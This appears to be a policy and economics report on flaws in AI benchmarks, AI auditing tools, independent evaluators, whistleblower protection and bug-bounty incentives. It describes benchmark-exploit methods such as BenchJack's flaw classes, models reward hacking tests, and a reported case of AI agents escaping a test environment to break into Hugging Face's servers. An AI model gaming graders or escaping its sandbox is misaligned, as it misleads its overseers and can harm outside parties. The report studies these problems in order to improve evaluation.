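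Running all five models on the 50 tasks took less than 12 minutes and cost $14.38, or 29 cents a task. At that rate, searching a 500-task benchmark would cost about $144, well below the $400 at which the outsider in the earlier example would search without a bounty.

That price leaves out the time people spend on the results. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 that matched no expert revision in under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. This was long enough to pick out 24 that looked serious, which covered five distinct problems, but hardly long enough to verify a biological method. For 500 tasks, even such quick sorting might take ten hours, or $1,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for reviewers. People's time is therefore already the larger part of the cost, but the total is still far less than the $82,800 that OpenAI's audit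 would have cost at the same rate.

Such tools can also cover far more tests than people could. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where about half of the problems were in the grading. Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings by hand and fully agreed with 73% of them, so the true rates are probably lower. Those 56 findings came from 12 benchmarks that labs use prominently, and the tool may be more or less accurate on the others.

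### Attacking a benchmark before models do

BenchGuard mostly finds tasks that penalise correct work. BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues at Berkeley built, looks for false passes. It directs a coding agent, a language model that can read files and run programs. The agent maps how the benchmark sets and grades its tasks, checks for eight classes of flaw, and then tries to build a program that scores as high as possible without solving any of the tasks.

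Four of the classes concern the test environment. A test may fail to separate the model from the grader, leave answers within the model's reach, rely on material the model could have altered, or give the model more access than it needs. The rest concern grading and include graders that run whatever the model submits, AI graders that a cleverly worded answer can influence, loose text matching, and gaps in the scoring rules.

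BenchJack's programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. That shows how far someone could inflate a score but not how often models do so, because BenchJack analyzes the benchmark's code in advance. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models only the task descriptions, and the models could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five benchmarks. That rate is probably closer to the risk in an ordinary test run.

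Wang and colleagues also paired BenchJack with a second agent that repaired the flaws it found. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, it often found new ones, and the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on four better-designed benchmarks. On two of these, WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop use, BenchJack found no remaining exploits within three rounds, though a stronger attacker still might.

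Repairs helped SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench much less. Their designs don't securely isolate the model's work from the grading, and patching the code can't fully fix that. This is a strong argument for auditing before release, when maintainers can still redesign a test without making published scores obsolete.

### How Terminal-Bench repaired 28 tasks

Even a thorough review before release isn't enough to keep a benchmark free of defects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, such as compiling software or training a small model. Before release, the tasks went through human review, AI-assisted checks and attempts to exploit them. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that within months the benchmark had more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. Some tasks had been faulty from the start, while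 others broke when software packages or websites they relied on changed.

The maintainers responded with an audit that uses several AI agents. One gathers the task's files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. Another identifies the main defect and drafts a repair. A verifier challenges the diagnosis and runs the reference solution to see whether it still passes. The agents can only propose changes, and a human maintainer decides whether to accept them.

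Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1 on 6 May, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Z.ai had flagged 11 of these in an audit, and others had flagged five in public reports and proposed fixes. The maintainers' audit newly identified 14. The counts add up to 30 because two tasks had more than one source. Outsiders had therefore pointed out at least half of the faulty tasks before the maintainers' AI agents did.

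In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. Outside changes had broken 12 tasks, and 8 had environment problems, such as too little memory for the reference solution to run reliably. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

Z.ai had published its corrections as a separate version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. It adjusted the environments of all 89 tasks to run properly with Claude Code, and reported that this alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. It also corrected 11 tasks whose instructions didn't match their tests.

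Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired the same 11 tasks but used Z.ai's repair for only four. Z.ai had rewritten instructions to describe what the test checked, which gives the model part of the solution. The maintainers more often changed the test to accept any correct answer. On five tasks, Z.ai had also added a note that the model couldn't read images directly. The note may help a text-only model but could hinder one that can read images. An outsider can be right about a flaw and still propose a repair that suits some systems better than others, so it helps to have a maintainer make the final choice.

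### What the repairs did to the scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a model paired with the software that lets it use a computer, on both versions of the benchmark. The rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), but some agents moved by up to three places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, about 12 percentage points, and climbed three places. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before, perhaps because most of the repaired tasks were hard and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks.

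Five tasks produced 62.7% of the total change in pass rates. On one, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the maintainers corrected a test that had rejected valid solutions. The published changes for all 28 tasks add up to an average gain of about four points on the whole benchmark. The repairs also removed some false passes. One task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the maintainers fixed a set-up that had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against.

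Faulty tasks also waste computing power. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Benchmarks as Software*, found that 28.8% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) in failed attempts at the 28 tasks had gone into work classed as solvable in version 2.1.

### Errors in the audits themselves

The Terminal-Bench audit had a precision of 57.1% (the share of flagged tasks that the maintainers repaired) and a recall of 71.4% (the share of repaired tasks that the audit flagged). These figures are consistent with an audit that flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired. Picking 35 tasks at random would have caught about 11 of the 28. But the audit had helped to choose those 28, so Buchanan and colleagues treat the figures as a measure of agreement with the release.

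Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks, provided a cleaner test of the audit. People reviewed a random sample of 34 tasks, including those the audit had cleared. The audit had flagged 14 of the 34, and the reviewers confirmed 12 of those. They also found three defects the audit had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader whose results varied from run to run, and a question with two plausible answers.

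| Audit | Standard for comparison | Flags confirmed | Known defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | 24 expert revisions to BIXBench | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 issues fixed in Terminal-Bench | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Terminal-Bench's own audit | 28 repaired tasks | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Terminal-Bench's own audit | 34 Harbor-Index tasks | 86% | Not reported |

The first three rows probably understate precision, because some unconfirmed flags may be real defects that the experts or maintainers missed. All these tests used models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a maintainer who accepted every flag would have changed many tasks that were fine.

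AI auditors also disagree about causes. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, mostly gave the same diagnosis for each Terminal-Bench task, with a kappa of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But for cheaper models, kappa was only 0.21 to 0.41 on which tasks had broken because of outside changes. The maintainers therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution to catch that problem. Their May announcement lists nine such tasks, while their later paper lists 12.

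Some errors leave no trace in an audit's results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks. The audit altered the questions to check that scores changed when the meaning did and stayed put when only the wording did. They describe five ways it went wrong:

1. Some edits never reached the program that computed the score, which made the benchmark look more stable than it was.
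2. The program that extracted answers from a model's text missed many of them. In one case it could read only 44% and counted the rest as wrong.
3. The scoring broke the benchmark's own rules. A score of 0.99 on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness, but it meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.
4. The calculation of error margins separated altered questions from their originals, which made the margins unreliable.
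5. One result had two opposite readings. If a model's answers don't change when a question swaps one demographic group for another, either the test is broken or the model is fair.

Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring errors themselves while fixing another fault. They noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores. They recommend that auditors publish a log of every error, including the wrong number and how much the correction changed it.

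The evidence for this warning comes from a single case study with two fairly small models, and it doesn't concern AI auditors such as BenchGuard. BenchGuard's findings point to specific lines that a careful maintainer can check, so a hidden error in the tool is less likely to mislead them. The warning applies more to totals such as Auto Benchmark Audit's 25.7%, which rests on 8,819 flagged tasks, too many to check one by one.

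### Finding a flaw doesn't pay for repairing it

Rerunning models can cost far more than searching for flaws. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens in its version 4.0 leaderboard run and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, those runs would cost $3,250 and $10,800. A BenchGuard audit of 89 tasks would cost about $26.

Repairs also take judgement. Some proposed fixes for Terminal-Bench 2.0 dealt only with the symptom, for example by loosening a test until it accepted the answer that had failed. A maintainer has to decide what the task was meant to measure, change the task, and check that the change hasn't created a new loophole.

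Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to limit the expense. When the first number changes, labs must rerun their models. When the second changes, regrading the saved work is enough, and when the third changes, old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public, so labs had to rerun their models.

Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support the leaderboard runs. Four of the five funders develop AI models, so they have a stake in the results. A small academic team may have no such backers and would then face the underinvestment problem that Esposito and Zhang describe.

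### Maintainers who would rather not look

AI makes it easier to search for flaws, but it doesn't make anyone more willing to disclose them. A maintainer whose benchmark appears in every model launch may not want to learn that a third of its tasks are faulty. A maintainer can also run an audit privately, fix the easy problems and keep quiet about the rest.

Users may do little to reward careful maintenance. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of their code repositories ran without modification. Researchers more often adopted benchmarks that had prominent authors or code that ran, but adoption was not linked to code quality standards. Users might care more about accurate grading than about code quality, but they would have to inspect the grading to judge it, and an author's prominence is much easier to check.

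Cheap AI audits make it harder for maintainers to remain unaware of flaws in their benchmarks. Auto Benchmark Audit published findings on all 168 benchmarks, so a maintainer can no longer assume that nobody will look. Labs and conferences could also ask for a published audit before they rely on a benchmark. At about $15 for 50 tasks, a maintainer would find it hard to claim that they can't afford the search, though they might reasonably ask who will pay to fix the flaws.

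### What is left for outsiders to find

Outsiders using a different tool, with different instructions, can find flaws that a maintainer's audit missed. Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and flagged 11 tasks that were not in the maintainers' proposed repairs. They checked the seven with major faults by hand and fully confirmed about 73% of the findings.

Other flaws show up only when people use the benchmark. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* credits its community with finding several cases of cheating and reward hacking on the 2.0 leaderboard. The maintainers now require a full record of every successful attempt. They give a zero to any attempt that exploits a loophole and remove submissions that cheat.

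Outsiders can also look for odd patterns in published results. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) uses statistics to flag questions whose results don't fit with the rest of the test. For instance, a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones might have a wrong answer key. Experts found problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions they reviewed. The method needs results from many models, so it works best after release, when a maintainer's first audit is over.

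Specialist knowledge will probably stay valuable the longest. An AI auditor can notice that a task's instructions specify one file and its solution uses another, but it may miss the problem when both rely on a method that a biologist would reject.

Maintainers who plan to offer a bounty should therefore run a cheap audit first. Under the price list proposed earlier, a false failure in one task earns $100. Auto Benchmark Audit reported major faults in 14.1% of coding tasks, which would be about 70 in a benchmark of 500. If 73% of those are real and each counts as a false failure, an outsider could spend $144 on a search and claim roughly $5,000 for flaws the maintainer could have found for the same $144. After an audit, the maintainer could save the prize money for flaws the tools missed.

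## The case for independent evaluators whom the labs do not pay

A maintainer who audits their own benchmark can keep the results private, and so can a lab that audits its internal safety tests. Supporters of independent evaluation want to give this work to people whose income doesn't depend on the results. Even if nobody lies, a lab that pays for a test can influence which questions the evaluator asks, how much time they have, what they publish and whether they get the next contract.

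Hiring an outside firm doesn't remove that influence. Suppose an evaluator expects a lenient report to bring in $100,000 of future work, but one evaluation in five is repeated, and a repeat always exposes a lenient report. The penalty must then be more than $500,000 to deter leniency, because the evaluator faces it only a fifth of the time. A regulator could raise the penalty or repeat more evaluations. It could also stop the lab from choosing its evaluator, so that a lenient report wouldn't bring in more work.

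### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the state regulator. An auditor could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

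Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
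4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulates, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most.

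Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This may be the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that choosing reputable evaluators isn't enough.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the plants received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. Plants could undermine higher fees with side payments if nobody checked the readings, and checks alone would be weak if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get rehired. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to recheck than many AI evaluations, because someone can measure it again with a second instrument, whereas two biologists may disagree about whether a model's answer is right.

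AI evaluation has little of this system today.

| Feature in Gujarat | Closest equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None; labs choose their outside evaluators |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | No pool, but taxpayers fund government institutes and some non-profits refuse labs' money |
| Unannounced repeat checks | Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but outsiders can seldom repeat a lab's internal test |
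| Bonuses for accuracy | None |

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch paid mathematicians to write the problems, and its paper on the benchmark didn't initially mention a funder. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. The same day, Epoch updated the paper to disclose that OpenAI had funded the work.

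*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, complains that nobody had actively told the contributing mathematicians about the funding. Its author believes that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. But OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch keeps to itself as a check.

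Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the group should have pushed harder for permission to disclose its partnership with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the material. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *bruce's shortform* points out that the holdout set did not yet exist when the dispute broke out.

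None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, but Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and had run a different set of problems. Readers had to take a lot on trust, and a holdout set would have been of limited help. Suppose a lab can see 250 problems and this access raises its model's score on them from 25% to 35%, while the model scores 25% on 50 problems the lab has never seen. The margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 13 points, so the comparison would not reliably detect the advantage.

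The funding let Epoch afford an expensive benchmark, and Epoch remained free to test any company's model and publish the result. Esposito and Zhang argue that private producers underinvest in accurate tests, which helps explain why a small group would accept such a deal. The clearest harm from the funding was that, for six weeks, people judged the benchmark without knowing that a company whose models it would rank had paid for it.

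### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Even a leaderboard that takes no grants from labs can depend on them, because it needs their models. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on LM Arena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies could privately test many unreleased versions there and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4. The study also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%.

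Picking the best of many scores inflates the result. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be roughly 20 points too high.

The site's operators replied that any developer could submit more models, so it was not unfair for one company to test more than another. They disputed many of the study's figures. They also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, which stops companies from reporting their best private result.

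This last point answers the selection problem well if the released model starts with fresh votes, because its lucky 20 points would then disappear. The complaint about learning remains, since a company that tries 27 versions finds out what voters like, and a small developer can't afford to build that many, whatever the rules allow. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from the site could improve performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate test that resembles the Arena. That figure is weak evidence of how many places a company gained on the leaderboard itself.

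Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, a lab whose models compete on the site, and the operators have since started selling evaluation services to AI companies.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still has to negotiate over what it can see. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the terms, limiting METR and Redwood, another auditor,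 to data from one week of the operation. So even an evaluator that publishes everything it saw may give readers a partial account.

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the organisations that would work inside the company.

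Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the task closest to searching for evaluation flaws. For six weeks from early December, its staff are to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. OpenAI has little reason to look for false passes in these tests, because false passes make its models look safer.

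Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce has editorial control over the rest of its report, and it will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

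The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could matter a lot for evaluation flaws because, as with SWE-bench's code-history leak, a flaw may first show up in the newest models, which OpenAI may not have released yet.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, negotiated a longer stay. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. That right partly substitutes for access, because readers who know what the evaluators couldn't check can discount their conclusions.

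Critics say the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reasonably argues that the partners are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to invite them, but that they don't have employee-level access.

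Government institutes face a similar constraint. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements that let CAISI, under its earlier name, test their major models before and after release. An institute can test models much more freely when anyone can download their weights. CAISI has published unflattering evaluations of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which had no say over the tests.

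### Rules for independent audits

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than these voluntary pilots. Signing is optional, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, they agree to have qualified independent evaluators test for severe risks, in addition to their own testing. The two main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, and when the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

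The Code also asks companies to give some outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against them for publishing their findings, if the evaluators follow certain conditions. The company still chooses who tests the model before release. But the AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and when it does, the company can't choose a lenient one.

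California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard written by evaluators that lists minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce has promised to document its conditions at OpenAI in that format. If other evaluators do the same, a buyer could compare how much freedom each had.

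### Employees as finders

Lab employees often notice flaws before any outside evaluator can, and to report them they need protection from their own employer.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

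Whether the act protects an employee who reports an evaluation flaw depends on the test. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a lab knows that a faulty grader rejected correct answers on a biological weapons test, but publishes the low score as reassurance. The act probably protects an employee on the safety team who reports this to the attorney general. It probably doesn't protect one who reports that a coding benchmark leaks its answers, because an inflated coding score seldom creates a catastrophic risk. The act also doesn't list journalists, benchmark maintainers or outside evaluators among the people an employee can tell.

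The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees and contractors, and in some circumstances people who go public. But the disclosure must concern a breach of the law, and a wrong answer key usually isn't one.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, an example of what employees worry about. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases.

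OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It didn't disclose the specific violations.

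The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that she had been given that access for recruiting, that IT had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had discussed safety commitments with people at other companies, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

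Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI may have confidentiality reasons for withholding its evidence and the researchers have reputations to defend. But other employees will respond to what they think happened. If the dismissals raise the perceived risk of losing a job from 10% to 15%, the employee in the earlier example would need a bounty of $42,000 instead of $27,000. Clear rules could bring the required bounty back down, because staff would know which conversations with outside evaluators are safe. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for such rules, which would also benefit the company if its account is right.

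### Skill, money and goodwill

Evaluators who take no money from labs still have funders. A non-profit whose donors fear AI catastrophes may gain from alarming results, much as a lab gains from reassuring ones, and a government institute may feel pressure from ministers who want investment. Having a different team repeat the checks would help with both problems, as long as evaluators are penalised as heavily for exaggeration as for leniency.

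A more serious problem is that much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the labs, which also recruit from the evaluators. Balesni helped found Apollo Research and Wang led a team at AISI before joining OpenAI. This hiring spreads knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to annoy it. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors, and a regulator could require the same everywhere. Auditing tools such as BenchGuard also reduce the expertise needed for a first search for flaws.

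The cost of repeating an evaluation depends on the kind of test. Rerunning a model on Terminal-Bench cost roughly $3,250 to $10,800 at the token price assumed earlier, so repeating a random fifth of all results, as in Gujarat, would add an average of $650 to $2,160 per result, which a lab could easily afford. Six people working inside a company for four months cost far more, and a second team would need the same access to repeat their work. A central pool could cover these costs if every large lab had to pay in and the fee were fixed before anyone knew the results.

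The hardest objection to answer is that independent evaluators depend on the labs' goodwill. Korbak and colleagues feared that their dismissal would become an excuse to end OpenAI's work with METR or restrict outside auditors. The first fear has not come true, since METR was among the four assessors OpenAI named the following month, but the pilot's narrow terms lend some support to the second. OpenAI can also decline to renew any of these agreements. In Gujarat, plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, some because they claimed the rule didn't apply to them.

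## Whether higher rewards bring in more serious flaws

The proposals start to conflict over how to spend money. If larger bounties lead people to report flaws that would otherwise go unreported, maintainers and their funders should pay well. If people who find serious flaws care more about a prompt reply or public credit than about money, most of a larger bounty would go to those who would have reported the flaws anyway, and the money would do more good if spent on a reporting channel or an independent evaluator.

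Economists measure the response to higher rewards with the elasticity of supply, which here is the percentage change in flaws reported for each 1% change in the reward. If a maintainer doubles a bounty and gets 20% more reports, the elasticity is 0.2. The best measurements come from software.

### Google triples its top reward

Google's main bug bounty programme had left its rewards largely unchanged since 2013. In July 2024 the company raised the highest reward from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for its least important products hardly changed. Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all at Google Research, studied the effect in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). They counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They stopped there because in 2025 other companies raised their rewards and AI tools for finding bugs became popular.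 They also left out bugs from special grants and events, which had their own incentives.

The team compared the main programme with two Google programmes whose rewards had stayed much the same since 2022. One covers abuse of Google's products and the other covers its open-source software, and together they received 367 bugs from 199 people. Very few people moved between these programmes and the main one, so any increase in the main programme did not come from people switching.

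Reports might already have been rising before July, so comparing averages before and after could mislead. The team instead fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before the reward increase and another to the counts after it. A jump between the lines in July would suggest an immediate effect, while a steeper second line would suggest a gradual one, which is plausible because a serious bug can take months to find.

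Reports rose 37%, from 35.4 a month to 48.3. The jump in July was about 13 bugs, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, and the change in slope was similarly uncertain. The total may therefore have risen for some other reason. Reports to the comparison programmes also rose, by 11%.

The evidence is firmer for some of the most valuable bugs, which the team identified in three ways. Top-tier bugs affect Google's most sensitive products, high-severity bugs allow the most damaging attacks, and high-merit bugs come from reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good.

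| Bugs counted | Extra bugs a month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Top tier | 2.9 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit | 4.2 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 5.6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

Reports of top-tier bugs rose from one every three months to more than three a month, and both the jump and the change in slope were statistically significant. But the elasticity of 7.24 is imprecise. The monthly averages imply about six such bugs in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after it, so a few more or fewer reports would change the elasticity a lot.

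The calculation also uses the average amount Google paid per bug, which depends on what people found. In the comparison programmes, that average rose by 76% with no comparable change in the posted rewards. The highest posted reward rose by 222%, and using it instead gives a top-tier elasticity of about 4, which is still a strong response.

Severe bugs became more common, but neither the jump nor the change in slope was statistically significant. Their share of all bugs rose by only about four percentage points, which could easily be chance. Higher rewards seem to have directed people towards Google's most important products and produced better reports, but it is much less clear whether they also brought in more damaging attacks.

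Some of the top-tier increase might come from reviewers sorting bugs differently, because Google redrew the categories in its price table when it raised the rewards. The increases might also partly reflect a separate programme for cloud products, which Google launched with some publicity in October 2024. When the team removed all cloud bugs, the increase in total reports disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained.

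On average, Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. That figure includes the higher rewards paid to people who would have reported anyway. For top-tier bugs alone, the cost per additional bug was about $17,600, which is cheap for a flaw in one of Google's most sensitive products. A benchmark maintainer might pay as much to learn that a grader accepts empty answers, but finding one more wrong answer key is hardly ever worth $11,500.

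This is a good argument for raising only the highest rewards. The price list proposed earlier pays the same amount for every affected task, so a maintainer could add a bonus for flaws that affect, say, more than a tenth of the benchmark. Finders would then have a reason to present several small flaws as one large one. The maintainer could prevent this by paying the bonus only if a single repair fixes all the affected tasks.

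### Why the number of newcomers stayed flat

The number of people sending Google their first report did not rise significantly in the six months after it increased rewards, even with a reward of $101,010 on offer. Newcomers found a larger share of all bugs than in earlier periods because a few of them were very productive, but people who had taken part before accounted for most of the increase in high-value bugs.

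Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professional from incidental researchers. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product or searching as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying them more changes little. Professionals earn much of their income from bounties and go where the pay is best. Most participants are incidental, so a higher reward can attract the people who find the most bugs even if the number of newcomers doesn't rise.

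Some of these professionals may have come from other companies' programmes, since the team knew of no large competitor that raised its rewards in the same months. If so, part of Google's gain came at the expense of those programmes. A funder who supports several benchmarks has more reason to worry about this than someone who maintains only one, because a higher bounty on one benchmark could just move the same few experts over from another.

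Benchmarks may also lack the professionals that Google's result depends on. Google's programme had been running for years before Google raised the reward, and skilled people already knew how to search its products. Hardly anyone can make a living from finding flaws in AI evaluations, because few bounties cover them. A maintainer who offered $100,000 now might get a weaker response than Google did, at least until people had learned the work and trusted the offer to last.

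Even at Google the effect may have faded. Top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, possibly because people had already found the easier ones. Total reports kept rising, but by then AI tools were making bugs easier to find, and nobody can separate their effect from the reward's.

### Low elasticities on HackerOne

An earlier study appears to contradict Google's. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, analysed more than 50,000 valid reports to programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimate that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size is between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme. Doubling the average bounty was associated with about half an extra valid report a month, when the median programme received four. They conclude that money is not the main motive for most hackers (people who look for security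 flaws) and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties.

The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Sridhar and Ng counted valid reports of any severity and found an elasticity of about 0.2, which is similar to Google's for all bugs. Elasticity was large only for the most valuable bugs, on which Sridhar and Ng had no reliable data, so they think their figure is probably too low. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care least about the size of the reward and the best hackers care more, which fits Google's results.

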